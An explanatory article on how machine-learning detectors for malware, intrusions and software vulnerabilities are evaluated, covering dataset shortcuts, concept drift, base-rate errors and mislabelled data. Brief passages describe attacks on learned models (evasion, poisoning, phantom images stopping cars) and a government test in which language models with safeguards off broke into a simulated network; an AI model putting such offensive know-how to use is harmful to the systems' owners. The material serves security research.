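# What machine-learning models can and cannot do in security-critical tasks, and how to find out

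## Learned models in security work and the questions researchers ask about them

Computer security means keeping intruders out of computers, networks and data, and limiting the harm when they get in. Since the early 2000s, security researchers have tried to automate parts of this work with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a program is called a learned model. Learned models range from small classifiers that sort files into harmful and harmless to large language models, which can read code, run other programs and carry out long tasks from written instructions.

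A learned model can be the defender's tool, as when an email program uses one to filter out spam. It can also be the target of an attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) recounts how other researchers made real self-driving cars stop by showing them "phantoms", images of people with no depth. A model can also be the attacker's tool. The project page *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security (MALFOY)*, by researchers in Berlin, describes simulated phishing (fraudulent messages meant to trick the reader) that adapts to each recipient's profile, language and apparent role. The researchers want to use it to improve awareness training. These roles can overlap, since a spam filter is the defender's tool but also a target for spammers.

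The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) described tests in which two OpenAI language models, working alone and with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network that had no planted way in. Much of the older evidence about learned models in security comes from far weaker systems, so it is best read as a history of how tests misled people rather than as a measure of what current models can do.

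### Terms and measures

A task is security-critical if a wrong output can let an attacker in or if an opponent gains by causing errors. Detecting malware (malicious software) and detecting intrusions (watching a network for signs of a break-in) meet both conditions.

A model's capability is what it can do with suitable tools, instructions and budget, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. A poor test result may therefore mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to elicit it. A failure mode is a recurring way a model goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. "It misses malware newer than its training data" describes a failure mode because it includes the condition, which "it misses some malware" leaves out.

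A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, not a learned model. Apruzzese and colleagues use a similar list: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, where "capabilities" means the attacker's power over training data, inputs and outputs. In their example, a spammer on Facebook wants users to click a link, knows that a detector exists, and can alter a post's text and image or change the account's behaviour. Most research papers on such a case assume that a single classifier reads the content and immediately returns its decision to the attacker, who can query it without limit. Whether a detector counts as secure depends heavily on which of these assumptions hold.

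Almost every score for a detector comes from four counts. True positives (TP) are malicious items that the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formulas.

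| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (detection rate, true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of malicious items that the model flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are malicious |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items that the model flags |
| F1 score | TP / (TP + 0.5(FN + FP)) | Recall and precision in one number |

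If a detector scans 1,000 files, 200 of them malicious, and flags 180 of the malicious files and 20 of the harmless ones, its recall is 180/200, or 90%. Its precision is also 180/200, because it raised 200 alarms. Its false-positive rate is 20/800, or 2.5%. None of these figures means much alone, because a model that flags everything has perfect recall. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative when malicious items are rare, because a model that flags nothing can then score close to 100%. Rarity also lowers precision, even when the false-positive rate looks small.

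### An opponent who chooses the inputs

The usual way to test a learned model is to hold back part of the data during training and then measure the model's performance on that part. The score predicts future performance only if future items resemble the held-back ones. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, meaning that every item, past or future, is drawn separately from one unchanging source. This is roughly true of cat photographs, because cats don't change their appearance to evade a classifier.

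Security data break the assumption in two ways. Some changes are unrelated to attacks, such as an operating system update or programmers no longer using an old library. The rest come from attackers who keep trying to get past the model. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, gives both as reasons why security data go out of date so fast that a large, representative collection is hard or even impossible to assemble.

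In *Security of Machine Learning*, the record of a July 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues describe a recurring cycle in malware detection. A classifier learns from known samples. Attackers look for kinds of program that it judges badly and disguise their malware to resemble them. The mix of malware in circulation shifts, the classifier's performance drops, and the defender has to update it. Retraining from scratch is expensive and requires storing every sample indefinitely. Training further on new samples alone tends to make a classifier forget the old ones, which could make retired malware effective again. Even when an update raises average accuracy, the new version can miss particular samples that the old one caught.

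Even if the data doesn't change, a test score can mislead because it is an average over many items, and an attacker has no reason to pick items at random. One of the seminar's working groups distinguished attackers who need to get a particular item past a filter from those who can choose any item, and the same filter can be adequate against the first kind but useless against the second. Someone who wants to get one particular film past a copyright filter faces the typical difficulty of fooling it, so the mean or median is the right figure. Someone who wants to get any nude image past a filter can pick the easiest, so only the weakest few percent of cases matter.

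The attacker can also interfere with what the defender observes. Nedim Šrndić, a researcher at Huawei, pointed out at the seminar that a malware detector never measures harmfulness directly. Its input is either a file, from which nobody can fully deduce what the program will do, or a record of the program running in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, where malware may not carry out the harmful actions it would perform on a real computer. The label in the dataset is therefore only as reliable as a measurement that the attacker influenced.

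### Three questions with no founding document

Three questions recur in research on learned models in security. Why do people understand the capabilities and failure modes of these models so poorly in security-critical tasks? How should researchers combine the attacker's view with the defender's? What kind of evaluation would show what a model can do against an opponent?

This agenda has built up since about 2010 through papers, seminars and grant projects, with some of the same people involved repeatedly. Konrad Rieck, now a professor in Berlin, contributed to a German-American research plan in 2021, co-organised the Dagstuhl seminar in 2022 and leads a group in which Thorsten Eisenhofer, another seminar participant, later worked. These sources do agree, but their agreement should count for somewhat less than it would if the people behind them had no ties to one another.

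Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised an early version of the first question in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on intrusion detection. Researchers had by then built many anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it, but hardly anyone ran them on working networks. Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks where machine learning had done well. Learning methods are good at recognising things similar to what they have seen, while an anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike anything in its training data. Errors are also more serious than in, say, book recommendation, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic varies enormously, and its owners seldom share it. Even a correct alarm shows the operator only that something is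 unusual, not that it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to narrow the task, state the threat model, and find out what a detector catches and why, instead of reporting a slightly better score.

McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021) looked beyond intrusion detection in *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, their report on workshops that the American and German national science funders held jointly. They found no agreement on which threat models are realistic, and complained that researchers treat all attacks as equally severe. They also proposed borrowing from older branches of engineering, which have long built dependable systems from undependable parts. Redundancy, the obvious technique, does not carry over well, because an input that fools one learned model often fools another, whereas two aircraft sensors seldom fail together by chance.

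At Dagstuhl the following year, the organisers began by admitting that nobody had a comprehensive theory or design method for the security of machine learning. They set four themes: attacks, defences, theoretical foundations and the explanation of models' decisions. The working group on real-world security gave the most concrete explanation of why so little was known, much of it about access and incentives. Companies keep their deployed systems closed, so an outsider whose attack succeeds often cannot tell whether the model or another component failed. Permission to test can take months to negotiate. When researchers do find a flaw, the company fixes it, nobody can repeat the experiment, and the paper gets few citations. Researchers therefore went back to public benchmarks, some of them decades old and very different from anything in use.

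Explanations of a model's decisions can also be unreliable. Rieck told the seminar that different explanation methods give conflicting reasons for the same decision, that some produce plausible explanations even for random models, and that an attacker can manipulate the explanation along with the prediction.

Apruzzese and colleagues, who credit most of their positions to discussions at the seminar, quantified the complaint. They examined all 88 papers on attacks against learned models, or defences for them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 80% ran experiments on benchmarks and 63% concerned computer vision. The papers also used terms inconsistently. A "white-box" attacker, supposedly one with full knowledge of the model, knew the training data in some papers but not in others, so two "white-box" results could involve quite different attackers.

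Researchers already disagreed about how to measure an attack's difficulty. The Dagstuhl group on that subject settled on the number of queries an attacker must send to the model, because other costs are hard to quantify. Five months later Apruzzese and colleagues, two of whom had sat in that group, concluded that queries are not always a good measure. They cited a contest in evading phishing detectors, where contestants used time and expert knowledge to devise attacks that needed few queries. An attack with a low query count may therefore have taken weeks of skilled work. The objection is sound, but human effort is much harder to record, and 27% of the papers in their survey did not mention cost at all.

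### Attack and defence in one group, and the system around the model

Rieck's group in Berlin focuses on the second question. When he joined TU Berlin and the research institute BIFOLD in January 2023, BIFOLD's *Welcome Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* (2023) announced that his team would act as both hacker and defender in a European project called MALFOY. The project is designed to use a learning algorithm that proposes inputs to existing attack tools, such as programs that search for weak spots, and improves from their feedback. The team also develops defences against the resulting attacks.

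In *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security*, the project's report for 2023 to mid-2025 on CORDIS (the European Commission's database of research results), the researchers wrote that work on machine learning in security had dealt almost exclusively with defence. They called that view "incomplete" because attackers and defenders respond to each other. The literature on attacking learned models has the opposite imbalance. Only 24 of the 88 papers in the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues considered defences.

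MALFOY's results are mixed. The team produced the first fully automatic method for generating a type of web attack input that experts used to write by hand, which helps defenders find the same flaws first. Attackers can try to disguise their coding style, but a study that tested both sides together found that defenders can still identify who wrote malicious code when they have samples of the attackers' code. Experiments on program memory did not give the results the team had hoped for. The report also described the offensive potential of learning algorithms as still vague, but general-purpose language models have since made that judgement out of date. TU Berlin's *Research Group* page lists a companion project, AIGENCY, that studies generative models as both a new tool and a new threat.

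In *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*, a March 2026 interview (Theobald, 2026), Eisenhofer, of the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken, argues that security researchers examine models in isolation while attackers go after the whole system. Many papers let the attacker set a model's input directly, but in practice the input has passed through several processing steps. A malware detector, for instance, receives a list of numbers that another component computed from a program. An attacker has to supply a working program, so an alteration that fools the model on paper is useless if no functioning malware would produce those numbers. Attackers can also target the processing steps themselves, or the model's output before it is used to make a decision. Differences between computers can even let an attacker trigger a fault on only one particular system.

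The stopped cars fit this view well. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the system responded correctly to what looked like a person in the road, and the attack worked because of the policy the system's developers had chosen. A more accurate model would not necessarily have helped.

Eisenhofer's claim that models are rarely the direct target needs qualification. Kathrin Grosse of the University of Cagliari told the Dagstuhl seminar about two studies of practitioners, one with 15 interviews and one with 139 survey responses. They found real cases of evasion and of poisoning, the corruption of training data, though neither seemed frequent. Such attacks may be rare only because attackers have easier ways in, and that can change once those are closed. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that investigators lack good methods for working out afterwards how an attacker beat a learned model,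 so some attacks may have gone unrecognised.

Eisenhofer expects a wave of attacks as language models become able to act on other software. Since nobody can make such models fully reliable, he wants designers to arrange the surrounding system so that a successful attack does little damage. A score for the model alone can understate or overstate the security of the whole system, because other components may block an attack that defeats the model or let through one that never touches it.

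## Malware and intrusion detectors that scored well in the laboratory

By the late 2010s, researchers had reported near-perfect F1 scores, as high as 0.99, for detecting Android malware. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that flaws in the experiments had inflated these scores, including those in their own earlier work. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) looked for such flaws across computer security and found at least three in every paper they examined.

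### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp and colleagues skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and chose 30 that relied heavily on machine learning. Six were about detecting malware. Four each were about network intrusion, finding software flaws, and website fingerprinting (working out from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting). The rest ranged from online scams to automated players in games. One of the 30 described Drebin, an Android malware detector that Arp and Rieck had helped build.

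Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. If doubt remained, they decided in the paper's favour. They counted a pitfall as absent if the researchers had corrected for it or narrowed their claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83 for the reviewers before any discussion, and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

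| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers fully affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | The "malicious" and "harmless" labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on a pattern that predicts the label but has nothing to do with security | 20% |
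| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings, such as the alarm threshold, on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers omit comparisons with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides something that matters in use, such as false alarms | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret a score without allowing for how rare attacks are | 10% |
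| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learned model itself | 17% |

Including partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Only 22% of all the instances were acknowledged in the papers' text.

Some forms of data snooping, also called data leakage, are easy to commit. For example, a researcher may calculate how common each feature is across the whole dataset before setting the test part aside. The training data then contain information about the test data.

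Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the 30 papers' authors. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, but on average they agreed with only 63% of the reviewers' specific findings. Arp and colleagues also concede that their selection of papers was not free from bias. The percentages are therefore good evidence that these pitfalls were common in prominent work, but weaker evidence of how common they were in the field as a whole.

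A pitfall does not always ruin a result. Arp and colleagues ran experiments to find out how much damage the pitfalls do in four areas: Android malware, software flaws, code authorship, and network intrusion.

### A detector that learned where apps came from

Many researchers take their Android apps from AndroZoo, an archive that at the time held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese app stores. AndroZoo also records how many antivirus programs flagged each app, and researchers usually call an app malicious if enough of these programs flag it. Selecting apps this way changes which stores they come from. About 80% of all apps in the archive came from Google Play, but 70% of those with at least ten detections came from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this will probably end up with harmless apps from one store and malicious apps from another.

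Arp and colleagues built two datasets to measure the effect. The first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores. The second used the same harmless apps but took its 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play as well. They trained two linear classifiers on each dataset, one with the features that Drebin uses and one with those of another detector, Opseqs. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up.

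| Measure | Drebin, mixed sources | Drebin, Google Play only | Opseqs, mixed sources | Opseqs, Google Play only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps when the malicious and harmless apps came from different sources, and 154 when they came from the same source. Accuracy hardly changed, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

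The drop could also have occurred because malware that gets into Google Play is harder to recognise than malware in other stores. The classifier's weights gave better evidence that it had learned the source, since one of the five features that counted most towards a verdict of "harmless" was the web address play.google.com.

In a more decisive test, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025, *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*) trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other stores. Its F1 score was 0.899 on new apps drawn the same way. When the harmless test apps came from the other stores and the malicious ones from Google Play, the score fell to 0.082. Flagging every app as malicious would have scored about 0.18. Four other detectors did just as badly, so the fault lay in the data, not in Drebin's design.

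Taking both the malicious and the benign apps from Google Play removed the artefact, and Drebin then scored 0.776. The same detector scored only 0.265 on apps from the other stores, so even a score without the artefact holds only for the store that supplied the apps.

Arp and colleagues also found shortcuts in the other areas, including a popular dataset of software flaws. In the authorship experiment, they examined two leading methods for identifying a programmer from code. The developers of both methods had tested them on entries to a Google programming contest, where participants paste a personal template into every entry, often without using it. When Arp and colleagues deleted unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. After they retrained the methods on cleaned files, accuracy was only 6% below the original score for one and 7% for the other, so the methods could learn real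 coding style but had relied partly on the unused code.

In the intrusion experiment, Arp and colleagues compared a rule from introductory statistics with Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for every network packet and feeds them through 13 small neural networks. The test data were a 119-minute recording of a network of three PCs and nine other connected devices during an infection by the malware Mirai. The rule counts the packets in a sliding ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count falls well outside its usual range in clean traffic, meaning more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the counts) above or below that middle half. With both raising false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

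The recorded attack made up so much of the traffic that almost any method would have noticed it. A real attack would probably make up a tiny part of the traffic, so the recording does not show that counting packets is a good defence. A simple baseline would have immediately revealed that the recording also could not show whether Kitsune's complexity was worthwhile.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

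A detector can avoid every shortcut and still be useless if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 99 attacks but also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless events. An analyst who checks all 10,098 alarms finds that about 1% are real.

If the false-positive rate is 0.01% instead, there are about 100 false alarms beside the 99 true ones, and precision is about 50%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b* (the malicious share of all events),

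precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*. In this example, even a false-positive rate of 1% is 100 times the base rate. Judging a detector by *r* and *f* alone is called the base-rate fallacy. The ROC curve, a popular chart, makes this mistake easy because it plots recall against the false-positive rate and leaves out *b*. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall, and discussing how much work false alarms cause.

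Measured precision, however, is realistic only if the test contains a realistic share of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious, ranging from 6% to 18.8%, and used 10% in their experiments. The best published score of MaMaDroid, another Android detector, came from data in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues reran it, its F1 score was 0.97 on data with 90% malware and 0.83 on data with 10%. Removing harmless apps from a test doesn't change recall, but it leaves fewer chances for false alarms, so precision rises even though the detector is no better.

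Large language models also lose precision when malware is rare. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro records of what 1,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, had done in a sandbox. Gemini detected 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, so its precision was about 92%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 10% if only one program in 100 were malicious.

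Saul and colleagues judged that too low for practical use, so they had the model write almost 14,000 detection rules from known malware. They discarded every rule that matched even one of 7,006 harmless programs. Applying the remaining rules first, and using the model only when they were inconclusive, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.24%. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, the model and a conventional classifier, and had a false-positive rate of 0.03%. If one program in 100 were malicious, its precision would be about 97%.

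### Data that change after training

A detector that performs well today can perform worse later because of concept drift, in which the data change after training and the patterns the model learned go out of date.

Cross-validation, the usual test, hides drift. A researcher divides the data at random into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Malware comes in families of closely related variants, so a random division puts some members of nearly every family into the training data. The classifier then only has to recognise relatives of programs it was trained on. In real use, new families appear after training, so the classifier has had no examples of them to learn from.

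Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Harmless and malicious items must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they call.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world.

They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 and 2016. Drebin's F1 score was 0.91 in random cross-validation and 0.58 in the time-ordered test, while MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A third detector, based on deep learning, scored 0.64. Going by the best published scores, MaMaDroid would have come first of the three, but it came last. To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the "area under time". With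 a score *f*(*k*) for each of *N* months, it is

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2,

where the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring months. A detector that stayed perfect throughout would score 1. The single figure can hide a useful detail, since Drebin beat the deep-learning detector for the first few months and fell behind later.

Drift remains a serious problem for detectors of this kind. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used a collection of over a million apps to train standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and test them on apps from as late as 2025. The best classifier's F1 score was 0.975 on apps from the training years, 0.595 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.472 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Nearly all of the loss came from missed malware. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 64%, while its false-positive rate fell slightly. A detector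 that ages this way raises fewer alarms, so an operator who watches only the alarms would see nothing wrong.

These figures show the worst case, since nobody would knowingly run a 2014 detector in 2025 without updating it. Updating helps, but less as the years go by. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) started with detectors trained on apps from 2013 and tried two ways of updating them, with up to 400 newly labelled apps a month. The better method scored 0.959 on apps from 2014 and 0.705 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The other ended at 0.206. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, likewise found that classifiers may not stay consistent even with retraining. Results are better over shorter periods. Saul and colleagues retrained a Windows classifier every month on 1% of the previous month's files, and its F1 score averaged 0.978 over a year.

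Kamol and colleagues also found that the internal structure of harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than that of malicious ones, so attackers cannot be the only cause of the drift.

Time-ordered tests need more care than just following the three rules. Chow and colleagues took two Android datasets that follow all three and cover the same years, and all five detectors they tried scored higher on one than on the other. The artefact of the differing sources explained part of the gap, and the dates explained another part. On one dataset, the detectors seemed stable through 2017 and early 2018 when Chow and colleagues ordered the apps by the date stamped inside the file, which is often well before the app's release. When they instead used the date on which AndroZoo had found each app in a store, the same detectors' performance declined over time.

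The choice of training year also mattered. The detector MalScan scored 0.42 when trained on data from 2015 and tested on data from 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend averaging over several splits. They did this on a new set of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, where the best of the five detectors averaged 0.59.

Methods that use language models may stay accurate for longer, because what malware does changes less than how its files look. In the *Trident* experiments, a conventional classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year, while the full system stayed at 0.975. *Moirae* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that judge Android apps by running them, without training on labelled examples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one conventional detector's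 accuracy fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. Both systems depend on malware showing its behaviour while it is being observed. The agents' recall was only about 77% on the 2021 apps, and most of the malware that Saul and colleagues' rules missed had done little or nothing in the sandbox.

Language models also create a new way for information from the future to enter the training data. The programs in the main *Trident* experiment dated from 2019 and 2020, years before Gemini's training ended, so its training data might have included information about them. To check, Saul and colleagues repeated the rule-writing on malware first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of it, against 94.2% in the original experiment, so leakage probably doesn't explain the rules' success in catching malware. They could not check false alarms this way because they had no new harmless programs to test on.

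### When better data do not exist

They lacked harmless programs partly because copyright often prevents anyone from sharing commercial software. Researchers usually reply to lists of pitfalls in this way, saying that they know about the problems but cannot get better data. Arp and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that sampling bias, inaccurate labels and laboratory-only tests sometimes cannot be prevented, and that ethics may rule out trying an attack on a real system.

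In such cases, Arp and colleagues ask researchers to state the limitation openly and reduce its effect where they can. If no dataset represents all Android apps, researchers can build one for each store and report the results separately. When Arp and colleagues did this with Drebin, its F1 score was 0.879 for Google Play and 0.838 and 0.807 for the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina. A random mixture from the whole archive gave 0.885, higher than any single store, which suggests that the mixture still contained a shortcut. For doubtful labels, they suggest checking a sample by hand or using software that looks for errors. In their own trial, one such program found 84% of the labels they had deliberately reversed and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the correct ones. They also ask researchers who use a well-known old dataset to test on recent data as well.

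More training data will not necessarily solve the problem. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) describes Windows malware detectors that did much worse on a collection full of disguised programs. Adding that collection to the training data made the detectors worse on another large dataset.

Even the most careful studies of drift break some of the rules. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the archive, because it was unclear whether they were malicious. Haque and colleagues did the same, as did Kamol and colleagues. Arp and colleagues say that uncertain items must stay in the test data, since a deployed detector has to judge them too. Kamol and colleagues also kept only apps that all their analysis tools could process, which cut about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. Haque and colleagues broke the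 third *TESSERACT* rule by aiming for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, to include more kinds of malware. The researchers explained these choices, so readers can allow for them, but nobody knows how the detectors would have scored on the missing apps.

Researchers can avoid some pitfalls without new data, so the reply does not excuse those. They can compare a detector with a simple rule, choose its alarm threshold without looking at the test data, and calculate its precision at a realistic base rate. In the survey, 62% of responding authors said that poor performance measures are easy to avoid, and 62% said the same of badly chosen parameters. Only 46% said the same of the base-rate fallacy, although a researcher with a plausible estimate of the base rate can avoid it with one line of arithmetic.

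## Classifiers that label functions as vulnerable

Programmers divide software into functions, named blocks of code that each do one job when another part of the program calls them. Most researchers who train models to find vulnerabilities give the model the source code of one function and have it predict whether that function contains a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on the subject from leading conferences and journals, published from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 88% used this function-level task, as did 95% of those from 2024.

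The data are easy to collect. When programmers repair a flaw, they record the change as a "commit" in the project's history. A researcher can search the history for commits that repair security flaws and label the earlier version of every function those commits changed as vulnerable. Other functions serve as examples of secure code. Two datasets built from such commits, BigVul and Devign, each appeared in 36 of the 81 papers.

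The best classifiers reached almost 70% accuracy on the Devign data, but a program that flagged nothing would reach about 54%, because that share of the functions is labeled "secure".

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A classifier can also label functions correctly for the wrong reason, for instance because the vulnerable functions in a dataset happen to be long. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six leading classifiers for this, all language models trained on code. They took the vulnerable functions in the Devign data, which come from the video software FFmpeg and the computer emulator QEMU, and added the repaired version of each. Because the two versions differ only in the repair, a classifier that detects the flaw should label them differently, while one that relies on something else about the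 function probably won't.

The six classifiers' accuracy ranged from 63% to 69% on the usual test data and from 29% to 53% on the pairs. Their average on the pairs was 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Scores far below 50% need an explanation. Let *C* be the share of pairs in which a classifier gets both versions right, and *R* the share in which it gets both wrong. In every other pair it gives both versions the same verdict and gets exactly one right, so

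accuracy = 1/2 + (*C* − *R*)/2.

The classifier CodeBERT scored 29%, so *R* exceeded *C* by about 41 percentage points. In at least 41% of pairs, it labeled the flawed version safe and the repaired one vulnerable. It evidently detected some difference between the versions but associated it with the wrong label.

Risse and Böhme also trained the classifiers on pairs. The classifiers' accuracy on new pairs rose to about 60% on average, but their accuracy on the ordinary test data was now only 56%, so learning one version of the task had helped little with the other.

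Wrong labels account for part of the poor result. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and could not decide on nine. A later check by Risse and colleagues confirmed only 47 of 100. If a function never had a flaw, a perfect detector would classify both versions as safe and score 50% on that pair. Even if only 47% of the labels were correct, a perfect detector would score about 74% overall, so wrong labels alone cannot explain an average of 43%.

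### Edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

Risse and Böhme also edited functions without changing what the functions do. They changed names, reordered inputs, inserted code that never runs, and added or removed comments. A classifier that detects vulnerabilities should give a function the same label before and after these edits.

On the Devign data, accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points on average. Renaming and extra white space made hardly any difference, but some other edits greatly reduced the accuracy of particular classifiers. Defining an extra function and calling it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, and pasting in code from the training data as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

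The usual remedy is to include edited functions in the training data. This restored 69% of the lost accuracy when the training and test functions had undergone the same kind of edit. When the edits differed, the average loss grew from 2.5 points to 3.2. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered some of the lost accuracy, perhaps because some of them resembled the one in the test. The classifiers had mostly learned to ignore the particular edits they were trained on, so testing only those edits would have made the problem appear solved.

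### Missing context

Risse, Liu and Böhme then asked whether anyone could do the task at all. Their main example is a function from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. The function divides the size of some data by num_splits, a number it receives from its caller. If num_splits is zero, the program crashes.

The dataset DiverseVul labels this function vulnerable, and the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2021-29599. But nothing in the function shows whether a caller can pass it a zero. If every caller first made sure the number wasn't zero, the same code would be safe and the right label would be "secure".

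To find out how common this is, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours independently examining the 300 functions, along with the repair and any public report for each. They confirmed a flaw in 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Many of the rest had changed only because of a repair elsewhere. For example, if a programmer fixes one function by giving it an extra input, every function that calls it has to change too, and the dataset then labels them all vulnerable.

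That left 151 functions with real flaws. For every one, the researchers judged that the function's code alone was not enough to establish the flaw. Most of the flaws depended on what another function returned or on the inputs a caller supplied. A few depended on definitions elsewhere in the program or on the user's system. The two researchers had agreed on 98% of these judgements before discussing them.

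Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a reasonable surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. Across both groups, 233 of 241 functions (97%) could be vulnerable or secure depending on code that the classifier never receives.

The standard here is certainty, which is stricter than a classifier needs. A classifier could still beat chance by treating a missing check for zero as suspicious, even though some caller might have made the check already. The 97% therefore shows that the labels do not follow from the code, but the code may still contain useful evidence. The figure also comes mostly from C programs, where a careless caller can crash many functions by passing a bad memory address.

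### Word counts and code metrics

If the functions lack the necessary information, something else must explain the high scores in published papers. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, ignoring word order and therefore the structure of the code. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 score | F1 score from word counts |
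|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On the first two datasets, a classifier that could not follow what the code does performed nearly as well as the best published models. Psychologists would say the test lacks construct validity, meaning it does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The Android detectors that learned which app store a file came from exploited a similar weakness in their data.

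On DiverseVul, a classifier using only word counts scored far below the best model, so the best model must have used something else. That may have been a subtler shortcut or real evidence of flaws, and the experiment doesn't show which. Risse and colleagues write at one point that spurious correlations are "the only plausible explanation" for the good scores. Elsewhere they concede, more accurately, that they did not prove the leading models rely on such correlations.

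The developers of PrimeVul, a newer dataset, removed many of the known faults by merging earlier collections, deleting duplicates, tightening the labels and choosing test functions newer than the training functions. Wang and Huang (2026) recount in *Security Is Relative* that some models' F1 scores fell from above 0.60 to below 0.05 on PrimeVul.

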